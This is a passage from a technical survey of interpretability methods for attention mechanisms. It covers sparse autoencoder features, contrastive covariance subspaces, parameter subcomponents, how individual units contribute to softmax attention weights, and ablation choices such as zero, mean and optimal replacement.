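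A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a dictionary of many thousands of directions, or *features*, from activations. It learns to rebuild each residual stream vector as a sum of a few of these features. A feature often has a describable meaning, such as "words about cold". Kamath and colleagues attribute each attention score to pairs of features.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used only the weights of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models to look for features that steer attention. They multiplied each feature's direction by the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ of every head in the next layer, computed a score for every pair of features, and applied a softmax as if the features were tokens. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten other features received over 95% of its weight, and a key hub if it received an average weight above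 25% from its ten strongest queries.

Liu and Deng tested these labels by removing a flagged feature from the residual stream and comparing the effect with that of removing an unflagged feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of matching size. Across 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, removing the query specialist changed the attention more in 93% to 100% of cases, and removing the key hub did so in 88% to 98%. The median effect was 43 to 2,161 times larger for query specialists and 9 to 37 times larger for key hubs. The percentages are a better guide than these ratios, which can become enormous when removing the comparison feature has almost no effect. Because Liu and Deng measured the attention weights directly, the results can't be due to the content that a feature supplies. But they tested each feature on the text that activates it most, so its effect in ordinary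 text is probably smaller. Their scores also leave out the rotation by position that RoPE applies in both model families.

Sparse autoencoders are useful when nobody knows in advance what a head responds to. However, training them takes a lot of compute, and they never reconstruct the activations perfectly, so part of every score can't be attributed to any feature. Dictionary size also affects what counts as one feature, because a larger dictionary tends to split a broad feature into several narrow ones.

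### Subspaces from contrastive covariances

An analyst who already suspects what a head responds to doesn't need a dictionary. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a feature they can name and work out which directions of the query and key spaces encode it.

Take a head that attends to items of a requested category. The analyst collects many queries and matches each with two kinds of key: keys that share the feature (a fruit when the request is for fruit) and keys that don't, with everything else as similar as possible. For each kind, the analyst averages the matrix $qk^\top$, which holds the product of every query dimension with every key dimension, and then subtracts:

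$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Anything unrelated to the feature appears in both averages and cancels. The diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ add up to the average amount by which a match raises the score, before scaling. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives a set of directions in query space and a corresponding set in key space. Lee and colleagues keep the fewest pairs of directions that account for 99% of the matrix's squared size, and take that number as their estimate of the feature's *rank*, the number of dimensions it takes up.

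They validated the method on a small head whose correct answer they knew. The head had to find, among 16 vectors, the one that matched a given vector in two hidden properties, each with several components. The method recovered the correct rank of both properties as long as they had fewer components in total than the head had dimensions. As a causal test, they took the keys of the correct position and a random other position and swapped only the parts in the recovered subspaces. Swapping both properties moved all of the attention to the other position, while swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. When the components outnumbered the dimensions, the head stored the two properties in overlapping directions, and the method could no longer separate them.

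Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In heads that pick out items of a category from a list, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1. Swapping two keys' components in the five-dimensional subspace moved attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, far more than the same swap in a random subspace did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so these heads must also use something else.

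The other experiment used prompts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam. A model can find the answer by order (the jam came second, so look for the second box) or by the identity of the word "jam". In the Llama heads that attend to the correct box, the order subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace rank 9 or 10. Exchanging either subspace moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces had a negligible effect. Each head has 128 dimensions, so roughly a tenth of the dimensions account for most of the choice between boxes. The exchanges alter only the keys, not the values, so this is good evidence that the subspaces set the attention weights.

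The method's main limitation is that it finds only what the analyst thinks to look for. In one example, Lee and colleagues divide each score into parts due to order and identity, plus a remainder that is visible but unexplained. The method also doesn't completely avoid the basis problem. Changing the basis turns $\Delta C$ into $A\,\Delta C A^{-1}$, which has the same exact rank but different singular values, so the 99% rule could give a different answer. RoPE limits this effect to the relative scaling of the pairs. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they took the queries and keys before or after the rotation. The difference matters most for the finding about order, because boxes later in the list are also later in the prompt.

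### Pairs of parameter subcomponents

All of these methods examine one head at a time, but several heads may share a computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the weights of an entire layer, so a single unit can span all of the layer's heads.

The method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called *subcomponents*. A subcomponent reads the residual stream along one direction $r$ and writes along another direction $b$. Many such sums are possible, and training selects one. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure then removes unimportant subcomponents, partly or completely, and penalises any change in the model's output. Some removals are random, and an optimiser chooses others to change the output as much as possible. Further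 penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small and make each one important on as few tokens as possible.

For two tokens at distance $\Delta$, the score in a given head is then, apart from a small remainder, a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent $c$ and one key subcomponent $e$:

$$\sum_{c,e} (r_c^\top x_i)\,\big(b_c^\top R(\Delta)\, b'_e\big)\,(r_e'^\top x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how active each subcomponent is at its own token. The middle factor measures how well the two match at that distance, and it doesn't depend on the head's basis.

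Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and RoPE. They divided its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which training left 9,972 in use, with an average of 205 important at any one token. The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 possible pairs in each of its six heads. A few of these pairs explain recognisable behaviour:

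| Query subcomponent | Key subcomponent | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| 316 (important on 97% of tokens) | 329 (important on nearly all tokens) | towards the most recent tokens |
| 316 | 119 (punctuation, newlines, some common words) | towards earlier punctuation and line breaks |
| 308 ("is", "seems" and similar verbs) | 218 ("it") | from the verb back to "it" |
| 308 | 485 ("there", "here", "it") | from the verb back to "there" or "here" |

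Subcomponents 316 and 329 are important almost everywhere. Without RoPE, a pair like this would tend to add a similar amount to every score, so it would have little effect on the weights. With RoPE, the pair matters because the middle factor is large at short distances and small or negative at long ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponent 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Ablating 316 also disables its pair with 119, so they then removed only the contribution of 316 and 329 from the scores of individual prompts. This also destroyed the attention to recent tokens, which supports their claim that the behaviour belongs to the layer and not to a single "previous token head".

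The pairs with subcomponent 308 show that an accurate label can still hide errors in the model. Verbs such as "is" sometimes attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and Bushnaq and colleagues call this detector "overzealous".

The decomposition reproduces the model only roughly. Keeping just the subcomponents with non-zero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition also withstands only mild attacks. When the removals are chosen in 20 optimisation steps, the output differs from the original by 0.83, as measured by KL divergence, but after 160 steps the difference is 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable. The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the available number eightfold, so the units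 depend less on an arbitrary dictionary size than sparse autoencoder features do. It is not yet known whether the method works on models a thousand times larger.

### Matching the unit to the architecture and the question

The architecture rules out some units, and the question decides between the others:

| Architecture | Question | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a dot-product score | Which units set the weights? | Single hidden units |
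| Recurrent network with an additive score | Which units set the weights? | Neurons of the scoring layer, after the tanh |
| Transformer with RoPE | Does the head attend by distance or by content? | RoPE pairs |
| Transformer without RoPE | What can the head match, judging by its weights? | Singular directions |
| Any transformer | Does the head use a feature that can be named in advance? | Contrastive covariance subspaces |
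| Any transformer | What does the head respond to, with no prior guess? | Sparse autoencoder features |
| Small transformer | How do several heads share a computation? | Pairs of parameter subcomponents |

Some recurrent networks, such as those of Britz and colleagues, multiply their states by learned matrices before the dot product. The original hidden units in these networks are fixed, but the projected dimensions are as arbitrary as those of a transformer head.

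Researchers can check any result about a transformer head by building a random invertible matrix $A$ into $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and repeating the analysis. With RoPE, they can use a random rotation and scaling for each pair of dimensions instead. The model's outputs stay the same except for rounding errors, so if the list of important units changes, the original list reflected the choice of coordinates rather than the head's computation.

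## Measuring each unit's contribution to an attention weight

A dot-product score $e_j$ is the exact sum of the units' contributions $c_{kj} = s_k h_{jk}$, so once an analyst has chosen the units, they only need to add these contributions to explain the score.

But an attention weight depends on the scores at every position, so explaining one score doesn't yet explain the weight.

### Three units and three positions

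Suppose a network has three units and attends over three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A adds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit B adds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit C adds | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Now delete one unit's terms from the scores, leave everything else alone, and apply the softmax again:

| | Weight of position 1 | Weight of position 2 | Weight of position 3 |
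|---|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Without B | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| Without C | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Unit A supplies 3 of the 5 points in position 1's score, but removing it does not change that position's attention weight. Unit C adds nothing to the score, but removing it increases position 1's weight because C raises the score of a competing position. The units therefore rank A, B, C by their contribution to position 1's score, but B, C, A by how much they affect its weight.

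The overall level of the scores is also uninformative in real models. When Liu and Deng averaged the scores between sparse autoencoder features, they found strongly positive values in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B and negative values in almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the negative values don't mean that Llama's heads give little weight to every token.

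### The centred contribution

A better measure asks how much the weight changes when a unit's contributions become slightly stronger or weaker. The logarithm of the weight is the most convenient quantity to work with:

$$\log \alpha_j = e_j - \log \sum_m \exp(e_m)$$

Raising the score of position $j$ by a small amount raises $\log \alpha_j$ by $1 - \alpha_j$ times that amount. Raising the score of another position $m$ lowers it by $\alpha_m$ times that amount. (*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) states the equivalent rule for the weight itself, which has an extra factor of $\alpha_j$.)

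Multiply all of unit $k$'s contributions by a factor $t$, where $t = 1$ is the actual network and $t = 0$ removes the unit. Each score $e_m$ then changes at the rate $c_{km}$. Adding up the effects of all these changes on $\log \alpha_j$, at $t = 1$, gives the *centred contribution*:

$$\tilde{c}_{kj} = c_{kj} - \sum_m \alpha_m c_{km}$$

This is the unit's contribution at position $j$ minus its attention-weighted average contribution over all positions. For position 1 in the example, unit A gets 3 − 3 = 0, unit B gets 2 − 0.665 × 2 = 0.67, and unit C gets 0 − 0.245 × 1 = −0.24. The measure is correctly zero for A and negative for C.

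For any one unit, the attention-weighted average of the centred contributions is zero, so a unit that contributes positively at one position must contribute negatively at another.

Subtracting a plain average is simpler. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) wanted a linear substitute for the softmax that they could divide exactly among a model's components. They define a position's "relative attention" as its score minus the unweighted average of all the other scores. In the example, relative attention is 0 for A, 2 for B and −0.5 for C.

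These numbers are easy to add up because they don't depend on the current weights. But a competing word with a weight of 0.0001 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.4, so a unit that lowers the scores of a hundred irrelevant words can look important even though those words would have received almost no attention anyway. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) replaced this linear measure with one based on the softmax itself because the earlier measure had brought in spurious components.

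### Why large effects require recomputing the softmax

The centred contribution is a first-order estimate, so it is accurate for small changes. Removing a unit altogether may be a large change. The exact effect on the log weight is

$$\log \alpha_j - \log \alpha_j^{\text{without } k} = c_{kj} + \log \sum_m \alpha_m \exp(-c_{km})$$

For unit B and position 1, this gives 1.14, compared with the estimate of 0.67. The estimate predicts that removing B will cut the weight from 0.665 to about 0.34, but the weight actually falls to 0.212.

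The estimate is too low because it uses the sensitivity of the weight at the starting point. The log weight of position 1 changes at the rate $2(1 - \alpha_1)$ as we scale down B's contributions. This rate grows as position 1 loses weight, from 0.67 at the start to 1.58 when B's contributions reach zero.

The centred contribution never exceeds the exact effect, and by Hoeffding's lemma the gap between them is at most $R^2/8$, where $R$ is the difference between the unit's largest and smallest contributions. Unit B has $R = 2$, so its gap can be at most 0.5, and it is 0.47. In Lopyrev's headline network, LSTM outputs lie between −1 and 1, so $R$ is at most 2 and the gap is at most 0.5 for every unit. If a unit's contributions differ by at most 0.5 between positions, the gap is at most about 0.03.

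Standard transformers put no such limit on queries and keys, and the estimate can fail completely. If unit B adds 8 to position 1's score instead of 2, position 1 has a weight of 0.999, but B's centred contribution is only 0.01. This is because the softmax is *saturated*, meaning that position 1's score is so far ahead of the others that small changes to the scores barely affect the weights. Removing B entirely, however, cuts the weight to 0.212.

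The reverse happens at positions with very little weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001, that is a rise of 6.9, which brings the weight to about 0.5, but the first-order estimate of the increase is less than 0.01.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that this causes real errors in large models. Researchers often test a component by *activation patching*, in which they replace its activation with the value it has on another prompt and run the rest of the model again. Testing billions of activations this way is slow, so *attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with the true effects in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching missed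 many influential queries and keys, often ones whose replacement changed an attention weight substantially.

One solution is to recompute the softmax exactly for each replaced query or key and use gradients only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than running the model twice. The estimated effect on the output still contains some error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) argues that most of this error comes from how the rest of the network responds, not from nonlinearity at the component itself.

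Recomputing the attention weight alone takes little compute. The analyst already has every unit's contribution to every score, so removing a unit takes one subtraction and one more softmax. The centred contribution is still useful for a first ranking of many candidates, but it shouldn't be the reason for dismissing a unit at a saturated position.

Exact removal has a drawback of its own, which is that the separate effects don't add up to a meaningful total. The effect of removing B depends on whether C is present. *Integrated gradients* solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual network. Take a baseline in which all three units contribute nothing, so that each position has a weight of one third, and scale all the contributions up together:

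| Unit | Centred contribution | Exact effect of removing it | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.67 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
| C | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.30 |

The last column adds up to 0.69, exactly the difference between the log of 0.665 and the log of one third. Integrated gradients is therefore suited to explaining how the units together produced the weight, while exact removal is better for studying a single unit. The results of integrated gradients depend on the path, though. If only B changes and the other two units stay at full strength, the method gives B exactly 1.14.

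### From single units to pairs of features

The same arithmetic works for sparse autoencoder features, except that each term now belongs to a pair. Kamath and colleagues call the resulting terms *QK attributions*, for query and key. An autoencoder writes the residual stream vector of token $i$ as a sum of features $f_a$ with strengths $z_{ia}$, a bias $b$ that is the same for every token, and an error $\varepsilon_i$ that the features fail to capture. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score before scaling is

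$$x_i^\top M x_j = \Big(\sum_a z_{ia} f_a + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} M \Big(\sum_c z_{jc} f_c + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Multiplying this out gives nine kinds of term. The most informative are the products of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, $z_{ia} z_{jc}\, f_a^\top M f_c$. The others involve a bias or an error on at least one side. If 100 features are active at each token, a single score in a single head has 10,000 feature pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

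To find which heads are worth examining, they also calculate how much of the first feature's influence on the second passes through each head, for any two features in adjacent layers. This *head loading* combines the head's attention weight with how strongly its value and output matrices convert the first feature into the second.

Working with adjacent layers keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. But it also makes the links through feed-forward layers nonlinear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

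### What the attributions found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their first case was the "Sally" prompt that earlier attribution graphs couldn't explain: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". The attributions suggest that the heads that carry the name forward follow two overlapping rules, one for attending to any name and another for attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

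The second rule works only if the token "Sally" already contains the information that it follows "Aunt". Earlier heads add this information. Their largest terms pair "first name" features on the query side with features on the key side for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

A longer name helps distinguish two of the matches that an attention head makes at once. If "Aunt Mary Sue" appears in a text, the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query match the same features in the key. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak, so at least two independent matches contribute to the attention score.

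Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used the same attributions in *HeadVis*, a tool for examining attention heads, to study a less literal kind of repetition. One head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The main pair of features is a query feature for the vowel sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after that sound. This has the same form as ordinary copying, with a sound in place of a word.

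In the antonym case, the model answers "grand" when asked in French for the opposite of "petit". Kamath and colleagues had suspected that certain heads reverse the meaning of a word, but they hadn't been able to explain what determines when those heads do so. The attributions showed at least two mechanisms, involving "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side.

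In the multiple-choice example, the question is when World War II ended, and the options are 1776, 1945 and 1865. Luger and colleagues summarise the result as a match between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for "correct answer". The query-side bias also matches "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when no query feature matches those features.

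The attributions also revealed a mechanism that Kamath and colleagues hadn't expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads, which they call concordance heads, attend from the colour to the fruit if the two fit together, and discordance heads do so if they don't. The pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention score in concordance heads and lowers it in discordance heads, while "banana" and "red" does the reverse. The model doesn't seem to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare it. The same heads help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

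### Testing the attributions by steering

A large term in a score might still have no effect on the weight or the answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore *steered* the features, scaling them up or down inside the model, and observed how its predictions changed.

The induction test is especially clear because it changes the attention scores without changing the content that the heads can retrieve. Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the selected heads computed their scores. When they steered the features negatively, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is strong evidence that the features affect the answer by directing attention.

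In the antonym prompt, suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but smaller effect. In the multiple-choice prompt, the researchers reduced the "correct answer" feature at 1945 and, in some runs, also added it to one of the wrong answers. They report that the results supported the mechanism.

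For the banana question, increasing a "red" feature and decreasing a "yellow" one in the queries of the relevant heads made the concordance heads attend less to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more to it. The answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" required stronger steering.

These tests show that changing the features can change the answer, but strong steering may push the features outside their usual range, so the results don't measure how much each feature contributes in the unmodified model. Kamath and colleagues present individual prompts and don't report how often the largest attributions pass such a test.

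### How other heads and positions compensate

Kamath and colleagues had to steer about 3–10% of the model's heads for the induction test to work. They suspected that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head compensates by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many heads.

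That result fits their explanation, although they leave a detailed study for later. It also means a feature can be decisive for one head's attention even when removing it from that head hardly affects the answer, so an analyst who looked only at the answer would underestimate the feature's effect on that head's attention.

A single head can also compensate for a removed position. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first position from the softmax moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only when both positions are removed.

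Gradients miss this. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* shows that a small change in a score affects the output in proportion to the difference between the value at that position and the average value the head retrieves. Both are 1 here, so the gradient is zero. Recomputing the softmax after removing one position doesn't help either, because the output stays the same. The analyst has to remove both positions together.

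### Competition and reconstruction error

QK attributions explain a single score, so on their own they don't explain why that score was higher than the others. Suppose a head gives names a score of 10, pronouns 5 and all other words 0. In a text with one name and one pronoun, the pronoun gets less than 1% of the attention. If we delete the name and the text is short, the pronoun gets most of the attention. The pronoun's score and its list of feature pairs can be the same in both texts.

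Luger and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss this kind of priority rule because they studied only one query and one key at a time. Kamath and colleagues calculate attributions, including negative ones, at every position, but have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

The problem is less severe for sparse features than for ordinary units. If a key feature is active at only one position, its pairs add nothing to the scores at other positions, so they behave like unit B in the example. A query feature paired with the key-side bias behaves like unit A, because the bias is the same at every position. Apart from the effects of normalisation and position encoding, this term cancels in the softmax, however high it ranks. By contrast, the query-side bias paired with a key feature can favour some positions over others, as it does for correct answers. Centring each pair's contributions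 across all positions would separate these cases automatically.

A correct explanation of individual scores may also fail to predict the head's behaviour on new text. Luger and colleagues studied a head that handles years, which the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". On each example, the attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested a rule for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried them all, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

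The method also depends on how well the features reconstruct the activations. The terms always add up to the score, even with a poor autoencoder, because the error terms contain whatever the features miss. The fractions captured on the query and key sides multiply, so if the features captured 90% of the relevant part of each vector, the feature pairs would account for only 81% of the score.

Lee and colleagues face a similar problem when they divide scores between named subspaces and a remainder. If two subspaces overlap, the one they remove from the query first gets credit for the shared part. They removed the order subspace before the word identity subspace because the order subspace has fewer dimensions. Removing word identity first could give different shares.

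In the multiple-choice prompt, Kamath and colleagues showed that the heads attended to 1945 because it carried a "correct answer" feature. They could not trace how the model had recognised the answer as correct, because reconstruction error obscured the inputs from the other tokens.

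## Ablating units to test whether they cause the attention

Removing a unit's terms from one softmax shows only what the unit adds to that calculation. To find out what the whole network would do without the unit, the researcher needs an *ablation*, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, then running the network and measuring what changes. The researcher has to choose where to change the unit, which value to put there, what to measure and what to compare the result with. It helps to make these choices in that order, because where the unit is changed determines which replacement values make a difference.

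### Choosing where to ablate

In a recurrent network with a shared vector, such as Lopyrev's original headline generator, an encoder unit affects the encoder's next state as well as the scores and the context vector. If a researcher sets the unit to zero while the encoder is still reading, all the other units may change from the next word onwards, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of one unit. The researcher should therefore ablate the unit only after the encoder has finished the sentence.

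In a transformer, a head's query and key dimensions affect only its attention scores, and its value dimensions affect only the content it retrieves. A feature in the residual stream is harder to isolate, because every head in the next layer can read it into its queries, keys and values. A researcher can remove it from the input to only one of the query, key and value matrices. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) similarly intervenes on whole heads, multiplying a head's query, key, value or output matrix by a small factor. Shrinking the query or key matrix makes the scores nearly equal, so the head spreads its attention almost evenly but still retrieves content. Shrinking the value or output matrix suppresses the content without changing the attention weights.

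### Separating the effect on attention from the effect on content

Ablating a shared unit everywhere removes both its contribution to the attention scores and the content it carries, so if the output changes, we can't tell which loss caused it.

Take the earlier example with three positions, where unit B adds 2 to the score of position 1 and nothing to the others. Suppose B's encoder value is 1 at position 1 and 0 elsewhere. Another unit, D, has the same encoder values, but its decoder value is zero, so it adds nothing to any score. The network's output is the average of the B and D coordinates of the context vector. Both coordinates equal the attention weight of position 1, so the output is 0.665. The researcher can now remove B from the scores, from the content, or from both:

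| | B's content intact | B's content removed |
|---|---|---|
| **B in the scores** | 0.665 | 0.333 |
| **B removed from the scores** | 0.212 | 0.106 |

A *score-only ablation* lowers the output by 0.453, because position 1 loses most of its weight. A value-only ablation lowers it by 0.333, because half the content is lost. These add up to 0.786, but removing B from both places lowers the output by only 0.559. The output here is attention weight times content, so losing the content matters less once the attention has moved elsewhere. The 0.559 can't be divided between the two roles in a single correct way, which is a good reason to report all four numbers.

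An ordinary ablation of B would have produced only the 0.106, but two runs are enough to fill all four cells. The researcher records the attention weights and the vectors from an intact run and from a run with the unit ablated. Combining the ablated run's weights with the intact run's vectors gives the score-only result, and the opposite combination gives the value-only result. In a network with several attention layers or output steps, the researcher must also decide whether to let the change affect later computations.

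Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, apply the second combination to whole heads. Their *pattern-preserving ablation* removes a head's output but holds the attention weights at those of the intact run. With the weights fixed, attention is a linear operation, so in a transformer without feed-forward layers the ablation subtracts every term that contains the head from the output. It measures only the content the head passes on. An induction head, for example, relies on an earlier head that copies information about the previous token into each key. A pattern-preserving ablation of that earlier head would not measure this contribution.

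A researcher can also replace the attention weights with those an explanation predicts and leave the values unchanged. Olsson and colleagues published a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who did this in transformers with two attention layers. Making the earlier head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head had caused. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

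*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) also gives heads fixed attention weights, but then resumes training. If this works, it shows that the network can learn to do without input-dependent weights in those heads, but not whether it had been using them.

### Which replacement values give the same attention

Suppose a query unit has the value 2, and the matching key unit is 1.5 at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2. Together they add 3 to the first score and 1 to the second, which favours position 1 by 2. Setting the key unit to the same constant at both positions removes this advantage. A constant of 0 adds nothing to either score, 1 adds 2 to both, and −7 subtracts 14 from both. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so for a given query every constant produces the same attention weights. Researchers who ablate a key unit in a plain dot product therefore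 don't need to choose between zero and the mean.

Setting a query unit to its mean, by contrast, can leave most of its effect in place. If the unit's average over all queries is 1.8, replacing 2 with 1.8 adds 2.7 and 0.9 to the two scores, so position 1 still leads by 1.8 points and the ablation has removed only a tenth of the unit's effect. In the GPT-2 head that Vig examined, the queries were almost identical for nearly every token, so setting a query unit to its mean would hardly change the attention, however important the unit was. Setting the unit to zero is better for testing whether it produces a pattern, and setting it to its mean is better for testing whether the pattern depends on how the unit varies between queries.

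The rule for key units holds only if the constant is the same at every position, so it doesn't cover values from another text or averages computed separately for each position. It also fails for Bahdanau's additive score, because a constant inside the tanh changes how strongly the other units affect the score.

With RoPE, setting key units to a constant before the rotation can make the attention scores depend on position. Suppose a pair of dimensions turns by one radian per token, the query part is $(2, 0)$, and the key part is set to $(1, 0)$ at every position. The pair then adds $2\cos\Delta$ to the score at distance $\Delta$, which is 2 at distance zero, 1.08 at distance one and −0.83 at distance two. Setting both dimensions to zero avoids this, because a zero vector stays zero when rotated.

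A normalisation step after the ablation causes a different problem. It rescales each vector by its overall size, so the constant that replaces an ablated unit can also change the values of the other units. For example, a network might scale a vector with two coordinates to length 1. Before scaling, the second coordinate is 3 at one position and 1 at another, and the researcher replaces the first coordinate with the same constant at both. If the constant is zero, the second coordinate becomes 1 at both positions after scaling. If the constant is 4, the second coordinate becomes 0.6 at the first position and 0.24 at the second.

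### Comparing zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

For value dimensions, whole heads and residual stream features, the replacement always matters. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways it can do harm. *Deletion* removes information that the network needs, and only this kind of harm shows what the component contributed. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network into a state that never occurred in training.

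They propose replacing the unit's activation with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, which they find by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average loss over a mixture can't be lower than the loss of its best member.

They compared the methods on the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". As a reference, they replaced activations with those from the same prompt with other names. This *counterfactual* replacement keeps most of the sentence intact, so it should cause little spoofing.

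| Replacement | Rank correlation with the counterfactual result | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Value from a random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the value zero itself rather than from the missing information. Zero ablation also gives the least reliable ranking. These results are for large components on one task, and single units could behave differently.

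An optimal constant isn't always the right replacement value for studying attention, because in a query unit it may preserve the unit's average effect on the attention weights, as the mean does. This ablation measures how much information the unit carries about the particular input, so a unit that produces the same useful pattern on every input could appear to do nothing.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, object to both zero ablation and mean ablation because unusual activations may push the network into a compensating mechanism that it doesn't normally use. They prefer to substitute activations from a corrupted prompt with a different correct answer, but such prompts are hard to construct for open-ended tasks. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation on reasoning benchmarks because, in pilot tests, the practical versions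 of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. If zero ablation and mean ablation lead to different conclusions, the researcher should report both results.

### Choosing what to measure and what to compare it with

To test whether a unit directs attention, the first thing to measure is the attention weight. Measuring accuracy alone can miss a real effect when other heads compensate, or pick up one unrelated to attention. The logarithm of the weight is often more informative than the weight itself, since a fall from 0.999 to 0.99 looks negligible but means that the total weight on competing positions has increased tenfold.

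A measure of the output can also appear to improve after an ablation even though the model has not become better at anything. Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 500th token and its loss at the 50th. Ablating most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning. They attribute this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left the model with more to gain from the context.

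The most important control is to ablate an equal number of random units. Any sufficiently large disruption will hurt a network, so the result for the chosen units means little without this comparison. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) zeroes groups of heads that respond to content or to abstraction and compares the effect with that of zeroing random groups, drawn five times. In Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares removing the 1% or 3% of heads that score highest for induction, blocking only the induction pattern in those heads, and removing an equal share of random heads.

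Ablating an equal number of other units may not be a sufficient control, because influential units often have large activations, and removing a large activation changes the vector more. A stricter control, like Liu and Deng's, also matches the size of the change.

Ablation results also need to be repeated in other models. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, removed one head at a time to test whether a model's predictions would better explain how long people take to read each word. In a model with 70 million parameters and 48 heads, removing the stronger induction heads tended to help, as they had expected. In many of their tests on two small GPT-2 models, the relationship was reversed.

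### Disrupting the largest query and key values

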